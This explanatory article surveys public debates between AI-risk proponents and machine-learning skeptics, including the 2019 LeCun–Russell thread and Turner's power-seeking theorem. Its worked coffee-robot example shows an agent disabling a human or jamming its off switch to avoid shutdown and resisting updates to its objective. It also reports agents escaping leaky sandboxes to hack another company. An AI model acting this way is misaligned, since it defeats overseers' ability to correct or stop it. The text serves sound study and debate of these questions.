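# Public exchanges between AI risk proponents and machine learning skeptics

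## Who argues with whom, and what they disagree about

Since 2019 a small circle of well-known researchers has argued in public over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity or permanently end its control over its own future. Three of them, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, shared the 2018 Turing Award, roughly the Nobel Prize of computer science, for their work on deep learning, the method behind nearly all of today's AI. Hinton and Bengio now think the danger is serious, but LeCun does not. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) describes him as the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned.

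A risk proponent is someone who argues that advanced AI poses a serious risk of human extinction or permanent loss of control. A skeptic, in these exchanges, is someone with machine learning expertise who disputes that claim. The label "skeptic" describes some of these people poorly, and a few of them reject it.

### The technology and the vocabulary

Most of the argument since 2023 concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a neural network, a program made of layers of simple simulated neurons. During training it receives a passage with the last word missing and assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives the example "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he…" in her essay *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026). Here "deserved" should get a high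 probability and "grapes" a very low one. A separate program then adjusts the strengths of the connections between neurons to make the true next word more probable. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had about 175 billion of these adjustable numbers. Further training, much of it on the judgments of human workers who pick the better of several answers, turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers now also run such models as agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks on a computer.

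Anything written in 2019 or 2023 is best read against what AI systems can do in December 2026. The philosopher Dan Williams collects the evidence in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). One common measure is the length of software task that the best models complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. It has doubled about every seven months since 2019 and every three to four months since 2024, so annual growth has risen from a little over threefold to between eightfold and sixteenfold. In 2026 AI systems found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software and solved one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's Claude model, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Forecasters did not expect this progress. In a 2022 tournament,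 people with proven forecasting records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025.

The abilities are uneven, though, and people now usually call them "jagged". Mitchell cites a 2025 result from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems, such as that five of the kiwis someone had picked were rather small. They found that every model they tried did substantially worse. Ethan Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, still finds important gaps in Anthropic's newest public model, but reports that they no longer consist of simple errors or made-up facts, which makes them harder to describe.

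Mollick asked whether that model counts as artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and answered "almost". He takes the term to mean an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. Other definitions are weaker or stronger, so a stricter term is useful. Strong AGI is AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do at a computer, including learning and adapting, but faster and cheaper. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. People who expect superintelligence soon usually expect it to come through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better still. There is some evidence that this has started. In an assessment Williams cites, METR, an organization that tests AI models, found that the benchmark scores of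 Anthropic's models have climbed almost twice as fast since October 2025 as before. METR judged that AI's contribution to the research probably explains most of the present speed-up.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an irreversible collapse of humanity's prospects. In a 2023 interview with Rudyard Griffiths for the Canadian outlet The Hub, the physicist Max Tegmark described three ways AI could pose one. An AI system might relentlessly pursue a goal that does not match ours. A murderous person might give orders to a system that obeys perfectly. Or companies, armies and governments might hand over one decision after another to AI, because those that refuse would lose out to competitors, until people no longer control anything. Much of the public argument has been about machines with the wrong goals, but misuse and competition could lead to catastrophe even without them.

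Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers and users intend. Bengio told Griffiths he thinks this is hard because whatever goal people write down will differ somewhat from what they meant, and a capable system can amplify the difference. Control means limiting the harm an AI system can do even if it is not aligned, for instance by running it in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment.

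An incident from July 2026 shows why the difference between "control" and "alignment" matters in this dispute. OpenAI agents autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini that the agents had done "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He was saying that control had failed but alignment had not. Few risk proponents would agree that alignment had not failed. Presumably nobody at OpenAI wanted the agents to break into another company, and a system that carries out its instructions in a way its makers did not want is close to what alignment researchers mean by "misaligned".

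### The people

Hinton, a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, founded the research institute Mila and, in 2025, LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer kinds of AI. He is the most cited living scientist, according to the CBS News (2026) article *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, whose headline reflects his current view. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the field's standard textbook. Tegmark teaches at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which in March 2023 published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems.

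Two other risk proponents come from outside academic computer science. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, heads the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. He is the lead author of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and soon moves beyond human control. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and widely read blogger, helped write it.

LeCun is the most prominent skeptic and by far the bluntest. He was Meta's chief AI scientist for many years and now chairs AMI Labs. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, describes it as a Paris company that builds "world models" for industry, meaning AI that learns how its surroundings behave and can predict what will happen next. Mitchell is a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, a New Mexico center for the study of complex systems, and has worked on AI and human cognition for four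 decades. Arvind Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton. The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026) introduces him as director of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. Sayash Kapoor is his regular co-author. In November 2026 the two of them and Rishi Bommasani founded STABL, a non-profit that will study how society adapts to AI and what limits AI's effects.

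### Three ways to be a skeptic

Roughly, the fear of losing control rests on three claims. People will build AI far more capable than themselves, perhaps soon. Such systems may pursue goals nobody intended. And their abilities will turn into power over the world faster than people can correct mistakes. LeCun, Mitchell and the Princeton pair each mainly dispute a different claim.

LeCun accepts that superhuman AI is possible but denies that it will be disobedient. In 2023 he told Griffiths that safety was "just another engineering problem", and that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make turbojets safe, before anyone had invented them. He thinks AGI will not simply emerge and that engineers will have to build it deliberately, starting with systems much less intelligent than people, which they can run in a sandbox and switch off. He also thinks it will not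 want to dominate, because that urge belongs to social species with hierarchies, such as baboons and humans, and machines can lack it, as orangutans do.

LeCun does not have this confidence in language models. In the same interview, he called them "intrinsically unsafe" and bet that more controllable designs would replace them within five years. The bet has about a year and a half left, and language models still dominate the field. In July 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported that he had called them a dead end. In October, according to a Korean report by Park Ji-eun (2026) for iNews24, he told an audience in Seoul that AI taking over the world was science fiction and that progress would come gradually, field by field. He added that today's systems only reproduce knowledge that people have already gathered, though he now makes an exception for mathematics and software development.

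Mitchell objected in 2023 that nothing of the kind was in sight. She told Griffiths that the systems of that year had "no agency of their own" and did not want anything. She would not guess about AI in 500 years, but she did not expect it to become capable and autonomous enough "in any near future" to replace people across their lives. She found it plausible that people would use AI to do harm, but she doubted that the harm could cause extinction, because modern societies have so many layers of protection against a sudden shock.

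Some of this is now out of date. In *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (Riley, 2026), Mitchell says she is surprised by how fast the field has taken off. She also says that she is not an "AI hater", that language models still lack the kind of world model people use to deal with novelty, and that science fiction has primed everyone to take extreme scenarios more seriously than they perhaps should. Her more recent work focuses on measurement. *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) presents her argument that AI is a form of "alien intelligence" and that researchers lack adequate ways to test it. This claim is weaker than the one from 2023 and harder to refute. It is also less reassuring, because a person who cannot measure what a system can do cannot easily rule out that it is dangerous.

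Narayanan and Kapoor do not consider themselves AI skeptics. They set out their position in the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not imply that AI's effects will be minor. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) restates their argument that a long chain of causes lies between better AI and social change, and that both benefits and risks arise when people deploy a system, not when a laboratory develops it. Each link in the chain gives individuals, companies and governments a chance to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put more weight on diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use, than on the speed of invention.

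Their emphasis has shifted on the question of recursive self-improvement. In 2025 they held that their framework would survive it, because many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system and no technical redesign can remove them. In July 2026 Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defended the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, and named recursive self-improvement as a possible cause. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), the founding statement of STABL, goes further in tone. It calls advanced AI transformative and lists alignment as one of several defenses, of which it considers societal resilience the most neglected.

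These positions overlap. LeCun also expects gradual change, and Mitchell writes with some sympathy about the "normal technology" view. But an argument against one position may not affect the others. The mathematical results of 2026 count against the view that capable AI was far off. They do little to weaken the position of Narayanan and Kapoor, who never denied that capabilities would grow, and LeCun can say that a machine may prove theorems and still do as it is told. Slow progress would not reassure Bengio, who told Griffiths that he would worry even if superhuman AI were 20 years away, given how little the world had done about climate change in several decades. Williams, who leans toward the skeptics himself, thinks their best arguments show at most that the other side is wrong about the speed and scale of change, not its direction.

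### The exchanges in order

- 2019: In a Facebook thread, LeCun, Russell, Bengio and others argued over whether a machine with a goal would try to protect itself.
- From spring 2023: Hinton and Bengio announced that they had changed their minds about the danger, and they and LeCun have disputed the matter in essays, interviews and posts ever since.
- June 22, 2023: At the Munk Debate in Toronto, Bengio and Tegmark defended the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and LeCun and Mitchell opposed it.
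- April 2025: Kokotajlo, Alexander and their co-authors published *AI 2027*, and less than two weeks later Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*.
- Summer and autumn 2025: Alexander and other members of the safety community wrote replies to the Princeton essay, and in September Narayanan and Kapoor answered what they saw as common misreadings.
- Late 2025: Authors from the two camps signed a joint statement of the points on which they agreed.
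- October 2026: LeCun told Forlini that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has warned repeatedly about the dangers of AI, was "completely deluded".

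## What counts as advancing an argument, and what counts as talking past

Two people talk past each other when their replies do not address each other's claims, usually because they understand a word, a question or an assumption differently. An exchange advances an argument when it helps the participants or readers judge whether the disputed claim is true. A reply's politeness has little to do with whether it exposes a weak premise or misses the point.

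### Disputes about words

Sometimes two sides agree about the facts and differ only over what to call them. The philosopher David Chalmers borrows an example from William James in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "going round" means being north, east, south and west of it in turn, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Once everyone sees this, they have nothing left to argue about. Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when people disagree about the meaning of some expression and the dispute arises wholly from that disagreement.

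Because meanings are often hard to pin down, Chalmers offers a test that requires no definitions. Both sides stop using the contested word and try to state in other words something they still disagree about. The new sentence must be part of the original dispute, meaning that if the two sides agreed on whether it was true, they would, if reasonable, also agree on the original claim. If they find such a sentence, the dispute is substantive and they can continue with the clearer version. Otherwise, they were probably arguing about the word. Chalmers allows an exception for words so basic that the language has no substitute, and "good" may be one of them. When the two sides offer rival definitions, they can replace the word with two numbered terms, one for each definition, and see whether they still disagree about claims that use either term.

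The word "intelligence" is a good test case. In December 2025 LeCun called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS", and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence* reports his objection that a definition limited to human abilities is not general at all. Hassabis has said that similar arguments confuse general with universal intelligence, and that brains are "in fact extremely general".

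LeCun and Hassabis disagree partly over the meaning of "general". LeCun denies that people can learn any task whatever, while Hassabis asserts that they can learn a very wide range of tasks, and both can be right. Neither meaning helps answer whether a machine with human breadth and far greater speed could take control away from people. Even if human intelligence is as narrow as LeCun thinks, it was enough to give people power over every other species.

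Rewording the Munk Debate motion without "threat" gives a different result. The motion could then mean that AI might destroy humanity if nobody took precautions, or that it might do so despite the precautions people will actually take. LeCun could accept the first claim and reject the second. He and Bengio would still disagree about whether engineers will learn to build obedient machines in time. Chalmers would call this dispute partly verbal, because it involves both a difference over a word and a real disagreement.

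The evidence suggests that people who disagree about AI risk disagree about more than definitions. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, studied what guests said about AI in long interviews on the Lex Fridman Podcast. They used language models to break each guest's reasoning into premises, then compared more than 9,000 pairs of conclusions about existential risk, one optimistic and one pessimistic in each. For each pair they looked for root disagreements, those that would remain even if the two speakers settled all the others. In the average pair, 40% of these concerned causes and effects, 26% forecasts, 19% present facts, 11% values and about 4% definitions.

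The 4% may be too low. Speakers left about two fifths of their definitions unstated, and the models had to reconstruct them. The study also compared separate interviews, so it could not detect people misunderstanding each other's replies. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the debate is mostly about words. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited*, a later philosophical article, warns that calling a philosophical debate merely verbal carries a heavy burden of proof, since philosophers tend to choose their words carefully.

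### Three other ways to miss the point

People can use every word in the same sense and still talk past each other, for example by changing the question without saying so. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die. Suppose you know that one face has a star on it, and you cannot rule out a star on three of the others. One in six is a reasonable answer to "How confident should you be that a star will come up?", and four in six is a reasonable answer to "Could a star come up?" Someone who answers "one in six" to the second question has given a sensible answer to a different question. Much the same happens when a risk proponent says that superhuman AI would be dangerous and a skeptic replies that it is a long way off. The reply may be true and may matter a great deal for policy, but it doesn't address whether such AI would be dangerous.

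Two sides can also talk past each other by applying different standards of proof. In the interviews that Koçak and colleagues analyzed, LeCun concludes that the catastrophic risks are manageable, because people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist and one of the most pessimistic risk proponents, concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, because that would take enormously complex software with no bugs for a century or more. Read strictly, these conclusions are compatible, just as aviation is manageable even though nobody can guarantee that no plane will ever crash. Yampolskiy asks for a guarantee because he thinks humanity would get no second chance. So the two men would do better to argue about whether people could recover from a serious AI failure, since the answer determines which standard is right.

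The last way of talking past someone is the hardest to notice in oneself. A background assumption can make the other side's claim seem too absurd to need an answer. Koçak and colleagues describe the central tension over existential risk as one between design and emergence. Some people see AI as an artifact whose makers can anticipate what it will do, and others see it as a process whose abilities and failures exceed anyone's foresight. Someone who thinks of AI as something like a jet engine finds "what if it resists being switched off?" a silly question, while someone who thinks training is more like breeding an animal hears "we simply won't build it that way" as a refusal to think. Each then tends to explain the other's psychology instead of replying. Some writers go further and hold that the camps have incompatible worldviews.

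### Cruxes

A claim is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would also change their mind about the main question. A double crux is a crux for both sides that one side believes and the other doesn't. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) teaches people to disagree productively by looking for double cruxes, a technique Duncan Sabien wrote up for the organization.

Suppose Ann wants a school to ban phones because she thinks they lower grades, and Ben opposes the ban. If Ben opposes it because he thinks phones don't affect grades, he and Ann have a double crux, and a good study could settle the matter. But if his real reason is that parents need to reach their children, grades are a crux only for Ann, and studies about grades wouldn't change Ben's mind, whatever they found.

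The premises that Koçak and colleagues extracted suggest that whether people could recover from a serious AI failure is close to a double crux for LeCun and Yampolskiy. The speed of progress probably isn't one, because although LeCun relies on gradual progress to give safety measures time to keep up, Yampolskiy's argument about bug-free software would apply at any speed. Koçak and colleagues nonetheless treat speed as the root of four of the pair's other disagreements, so the two could easily spend most of an exchange on speed without addressing Yampolskiy's main reason.

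### Five signs of advance

An exchange has advanced the argument if at least one of these things has happened:

- The participants have isolated a premise. They can name the step they disagree about and say which other steps they share.
- Someone has answered an objection or conceded it. Repeating the original claim more forcefully is not an answer.
- Someone has brought in a new consideration, meaning a fact or argument that bears on the claim and that the other side had not yet dealt with.
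- Someone has made a claim testable by saying what would count against it, and preferably by when. LeCun's five-year bet against language models qualifies.
- Someone has revised a view and given a reason that bears on the claim.

People usually hope for the last of these, but it is a poor measure on its own because even careful researchers rarely switch sides. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, questioned 29 scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, in which researchers with opposing theories design a study together. About 34% reported that views had shifted, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave answers too complicated to put in either group. One said of people's minds that "they just open them a little wider". The conditions were also favorable, since nearly all the scholars came from projects that had been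 published or were about to be.

The five signs have little to do with winning over an audience. Listeners can move toward a speaker who is funny or reassuring even when the premises of the argument haven't changed. A vote also depends on who attends. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of an event at Harvard University. Before the event, their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment was 50.5%. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2%. Differences in wording and date account for some of the gap, but people who go to an evening event on AI risk are clearly an unusual group, and a swing among them is weak evidence of the quality of the arguments.

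An exchange can advance an argument even when it changes few minds. In spring 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not, most of the latter forecasters with excellent records, spent eight weeks trying to understand their disagreement. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the other group's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Several participants who moved gave reasons unrelated to the discussions, so the exchange almost entirely failed to persuade. But the groups also learned that they differed much less about the next thousand years. Over that period, and counting a wider range of terrible outcomes, their medians were 40% and 30%, so much of the gap had come from how soon things would happen and which outcomes counted. This was progress, as Chalmers says of any move from a muddled disagreement to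 a clarified one, but it was limited. One of the best questions they found that would have an answer by 2030 was expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

Two sides can also agree on something false. In the 2022 tournament whose forecasters gave AI little chance of a mathematics gold medal, AI experts and generalist forecasters disagreed sharply about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups nevertheless underestimated AI progress. Language models scored well above their forecasts on three standard tests, and the generalists were further off than the experts. Any argument that took slow progress as common ground would have started from a false premise. Two people can also seem to agree because they accept the same sentence but mean different things by it.

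### What a survey of experts found

Severin Field surveyed AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, about a sixth worked in industry, and fewer than a tenth were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship program that Field also belonged to.

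The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that talk of catastrophic risk is overstated, and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. The clusters are loose, since Field drew a link between two beliefs wherever the correlation reached 0.25, and plenty of people must hold a mixture.

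Respondents also appeared to share some common ground, with 77% agreeing that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so unless different people answered the two questions, at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both. These views are compatible, since a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve some concern. But the written comments suggest that respondents also had different catastrophes in mind. One person dismissed "evil AI destroying humanity" and worried about unethical corporations, while another worried about slow damage to society from things like fake news and inequality. The 77% therefore probably includes people who agreed with the same statement but meant different risks by it.

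Field's most quoted finding concerns instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will have the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% of respondents knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all, which does not match the detailed results. Those who knew the term were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated. The contrast was larger for "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the people familiar with that term, 15% thought we could always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

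Field suggests that some skepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research more than from disagreement with its premises, but the survey cannot show this. Learning the arguments may make people worry, but people who already worry also seek out the arguments. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and rejecting the idea that risks are overstated was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The handful of safety researchers, who know the vocabulary and worry far more than everyone else, could account for much of that correlation. Safety researchers also knew slightly less than the others about standard machine learning, so a skeptic could use the same reasoning to say that worry comes from ignorance of how the technology works.

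Field also ran an experiment within the survey, randomly assigning each respondent one of four short texts, three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article, and then asking about their beliefs again. Views barely changed, whichever text people read. This is weak evidence against the idea that skeptics only need to hear the arguments, because the excerpts took only five minutes to read and only 87 people got past that stage. Ignorance of the arguments might explain the average NeurIPS author's skepticism, but it cannot explain that of LeCun, the best-known skeptic, who was already arguing about self-preserving machines in the 2019 Facebook thread.

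## Whether a machine with a goal will protect itself: the 2019 exchange

The Facebook thread grew out of *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an opinion piece by LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador, published in Scientific American on September 26, 2019. They use evolution to support LeCun's view that machines need not want to dominate. Animals have survival instincts because survival helped their ancestors reproduce. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they see no reason for AI to have such an instinct. They also argue that intelligence only supplies the means to a goal, and that people choose the goal.

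LeCun shared the piece on Facebook. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* transcribes the argument that followed in the comments. A reader named Elliot Olds opened by raising instrumental convergence. He argued that a capable AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market will resist being shut down, because a shutdown would interfere with that goal, and will seek power, because more power would help. Olds complained that LeCun often wrote about AI risk but had never addressed this point.

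### Russell's argument and the replies

Russell put the argument in terms of a Markov decision process, or MDP, a standard mathematical model of choice. An MDP lists the situations an agent can be in, the actions open to it, the probability that each action leads to each new situation, and the rewards. Russell's agent is a robot that fetches coffee. The argument has four premises, the last of them partly unstated:

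1. The robot's only reward comes from fetching the coffee, and it picks whatever plan has the highest expected reward.
2. There is some probability, however small, that a human will switch the robot off first.
3. A robot that is off cannot fetch coffee.
4. The robot can disable the human, and doing so costs it nothing.

The best plan therefore includes disabling the human. The robot needs no hatred, ambition or built-in instinct, only the goal of fetching the coffee. Russell added that nobody could answer the point, because it was "a simple mathematical observation".

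Bengio asked LeCun for a response, and LeCun gave five:

1. The robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, and people can then turn it off.
2. Only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms.
3. Only an incompetent designer would leave out a way to add new terms when unforeseen bad behavior appears. People have education and laws for this purpose.
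4. Even a superintelligent machine is physically vulnerable. A virus is far less intelligent than a person and can still kill one.
5. A second machine built solely to neutralize the first would always win, given similar computing resources, because specialized machines beat general ones.

None of these replies disputes Russell's conclusion about the robot he described. LeCun said he understood the argument perfectly well but thought it relevant only to a fantasy world where people are clever enough to build superintelligence and foolish enough to give it "moronic objectives with no safeguards". In his first reply, he granted that the robot has a reason to protect itself until the coffee arrives. That reply also fails for goals that are never finished, such as Olds's stock-market example. The replies about viruses and specialized machines concern what people could do after a failure, and the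 virus example supports both sides, since it shows that something can kill people without being strong or large.

Zador disputed the claim that disabling the human is the best plan. He argued that killing people is risky for any robot that is not all-powerful, because humans will retaliate or build "protector robots" at least as well armed. An all-powerful robot, he said, would have endless other ways to survive, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that Zador had changed the problem, which he compared to denying that 2 + 2 = 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. He added that researchers also want to avoid a robot that nobody can switch off.

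### The coffee robot in numbers

A simple calculation shows what each side gets right. Suppose the robot values the coffee at 1 and everything else at 0, and there is a 0.05 chance that the human switches it off before it delivers. Its expected reward is 0.95 if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it disables the human first, so it disables the human and gains 0.05. The gain equals the chance of being switched off, so it is positive whenever that chance is above zero.

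With the kind of safeguard LeCun had in mind, a penalty *c* for disabling a human, disabling is worth 1 − *c*, and the robot does better to leave the human alone whenever *c* is greater than 0.05. Any sensible designer would set the penalty thousands of times higher than that. The example also supports LeCun's remark that instrumental goals are much weaker drives than built-in ones. Survival matters to the robot only as a means of getting the coffee, and here it is worth just a twentieth of a cup.

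The retaliation Zador describes works in the same way. If there is a probability *q* that people strike back and the coffee never arrives, disabling the human is worth 1 − *q*, and the robot leaves the human alone whenever *q* is greater than 0.05. With both changes, it leaves the human alone whenever *q* + *c* is greater than 0.05.

So far the argument favors LeCun and Zador. But suppose the robot can also quietly jam the off switch, an action the designers did not list. This protects its ability to fetch the coffee just as well as disabling the human would. It incurs no penalty because it disables nobody, and it provokes no retaliation if nobody notices.

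| Version of the problem | Leave the human alone | Disable the human | Jam the switch | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's original | 0.95 | 1.00 | not available | Disable |
| Small penalty, *c* = 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.97 | not available | Disable |
| Small penalty and retaliation, *c* = *q* = 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.94 | not available | Leave alone |
| Large penalty, *c* = 10 | 0.95 | −9.00 | not available | Leave alone |
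| Large penalty, plus the unlisted action | 0.95 | −9.00 | 1.00 | Jam |

In the last row, raising the penalty to a million would change nothing. Zador's force field is this kind of action. He offered it as reassurance, because a robot that can protect its switch has no need to kill anyone, but people would be unable to stop such a robot.

LeCun and Russell therefore agree about the mathematics but disagree about whether the model resembles anything people would build. LeCun's answer to the jammed switch would be to update the objective as soon as someone noticed the trick. But an update forbidding the robot to jam the switch lowers its expected reward from 1 to 0.95, so the robot gains 0.05 by preventing the update. Late in the thread, LeCun wrote that the two sides might disagree about the risk of objectives that are "(somehow) un-modifiable". The coffee robot example shows how an objective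 could become so, because the same incentive that makes the robot protect its switch makes it protect its objective. A designer could instead penalize any loss of the human's ability to switch the robot off or correct it. This would cover every trick at once, provided the designer could define that loss well enough. LeCun's later designs for obedient AI try to build limits in from the start.

Russell's own remedy was to make the robot unsure of its objective. Suppose the human reaches for the switch only when she has seen something the robot has missed, such as a child in its path, and that carrying on would then do harm of size *H*. Leaving her alone is still worth 0.95, because the robot fetches the coffee in the harmless cases and stops in the others. Disabling her or jamming the switch is worth 0.95 − 0.05*H*. If *H* is greater than zero, the robot does best to leave both her and the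 switch alone, and nobody has to anticipate either trick. But the remedy depends on the robot having good reason to trust her judgment, because if she switched it off by mistake often enough, the incentive to stop her would return.

### What the thread achieved

Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, agreed that it would be easy to build a badly aligned coffee robot but asked why anyone would. She said designers should give such a machine priorities that rank a life above coffee. She called this a research challenge and expected to see it solved. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute replied that there are too many caveats to write into every objective. He also pointed to strong economic pressure to sell AI before it is safe enough.

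Russell answered Rossi's question with the example of Facebook, LeCun's employer. Facebook had once chosen what to show people by maximizing clicks, and LeCun had mentioned that it stopped doing so years earlier. Russell took this as proof that competent people do put the wrong objective into very powerful systems, while LeCun took it as proof that they notice and correct the mistake. Both readings fit the facts, but Facebook's ranking software could not resist the change, so the example cannot show whether people could correct a machine that could resist.

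Bengio tried to sum up the disagreement as a question of whether people could handle misaligned values, which he thought they might, but not for sure. He suggested that perhaps LeCun and Zador would be content with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk when humanity's existence was at stake. He also worried that someone foolish or greedy for power might release a dangerous AI even if the technical problem had a solution. LeCun then listed what everyone might accept: nobody can predict all the effects of a fixed set of incentives, so objectives must be open to change; people must change them whenever bad effects appear; and there should be an easy way to train their finer points through interaction.

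Judged by the five signs of advance, the thread was more productive than its tone suggests. LeCun's list and his remark about unmodifiable objectives isolated a premise, locating the disagreement fairly exactly. The participants also raised new considerations, chiefly Mallah's point about commercial pressure and Bengio's about misuse. They did less well at answering objections. Russell's only response to LeCun's claim that safeguard terms are easy to write was that the whole approach of fixed objectives should be abandoned, and none of the optimists responded to Mallah's point.

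Nobody proposed a way to test their claims or said they had changed their mind. LeCun came close to ruling out a test when he said they were "arguing about the sex of angels" because nobody had even the beginnings of a design for autonomous AI. Russell replied that people don't need to know how a future system will pursue its objective to see that a wrong objective is a problem. LeCun was right that no such design existed in 2019, but companies now sell AI agents, and researchers can test whether those agents protect themselves.

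In a later review, Alexander Turner, then a researcher at Oregon State University, called the debate "really, really confused" and said that it could disorient a newcomer, although he often agreed with Russell and Bengio and thought that LeCun and Zador sometimes made good points. He noted that even if evolution produces a survival instinct, the article had not shown that nothing else can. His main complaint was that every participant had missed the right question, which was how likely it is, given a particular environment and one's beliefs about the goals an AI might have, that seeking power is the best strategy or that the AI will learn to seek it. Russell had shown that self-protection is optimal for one goal in one environment, and his critics had shown that it is not optimal for another goal, but neither example establishes which case is typical.

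### How typical the coffee robot is

Turner was working on that question when the thread appeared. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave an answer for idealized agents. The final version appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2021. The paper cites both the article and the thread.

The core of the proof is a counting argument. Suppose a robot can end up in any of four places, one of which is "switched off" and allows no return. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these places, and "switched off" gets the highest reward in only 6 of them. In the other 18, the best plan avoids shutdown. More generally, any set of rewards that favors shutdown becomes one that favors staying on if the reward for being off is swapped with the reward for another place. The more places a working robot can reach, the more such swaps exist, so goals that favor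 staying on outnumber those that favor shutdown.

Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a situation as its average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here V\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can expect from situation *s* onward, R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, γ is how much the agent values later rewards, and E is the average over possible goals. An agent that is switched off has little power, whatever its goal. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, its power is 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can pick the better of two places and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

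The theorem is correct, but it makes strong assumptions. The environment must be finite and fully visible to the agent, and the agent must always act optimally. The shutdown result also assumes that the agent maximizes only its average reward over unlimited time. "Most" counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, whereas designers choose goals with care, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. They also state that they have not proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power. Turner has since gone further and called it a misconception to treat the reward used in training as the resulting system's goal. In his view, reward shapes a system's habits, but the system need not end up pursuing reward.

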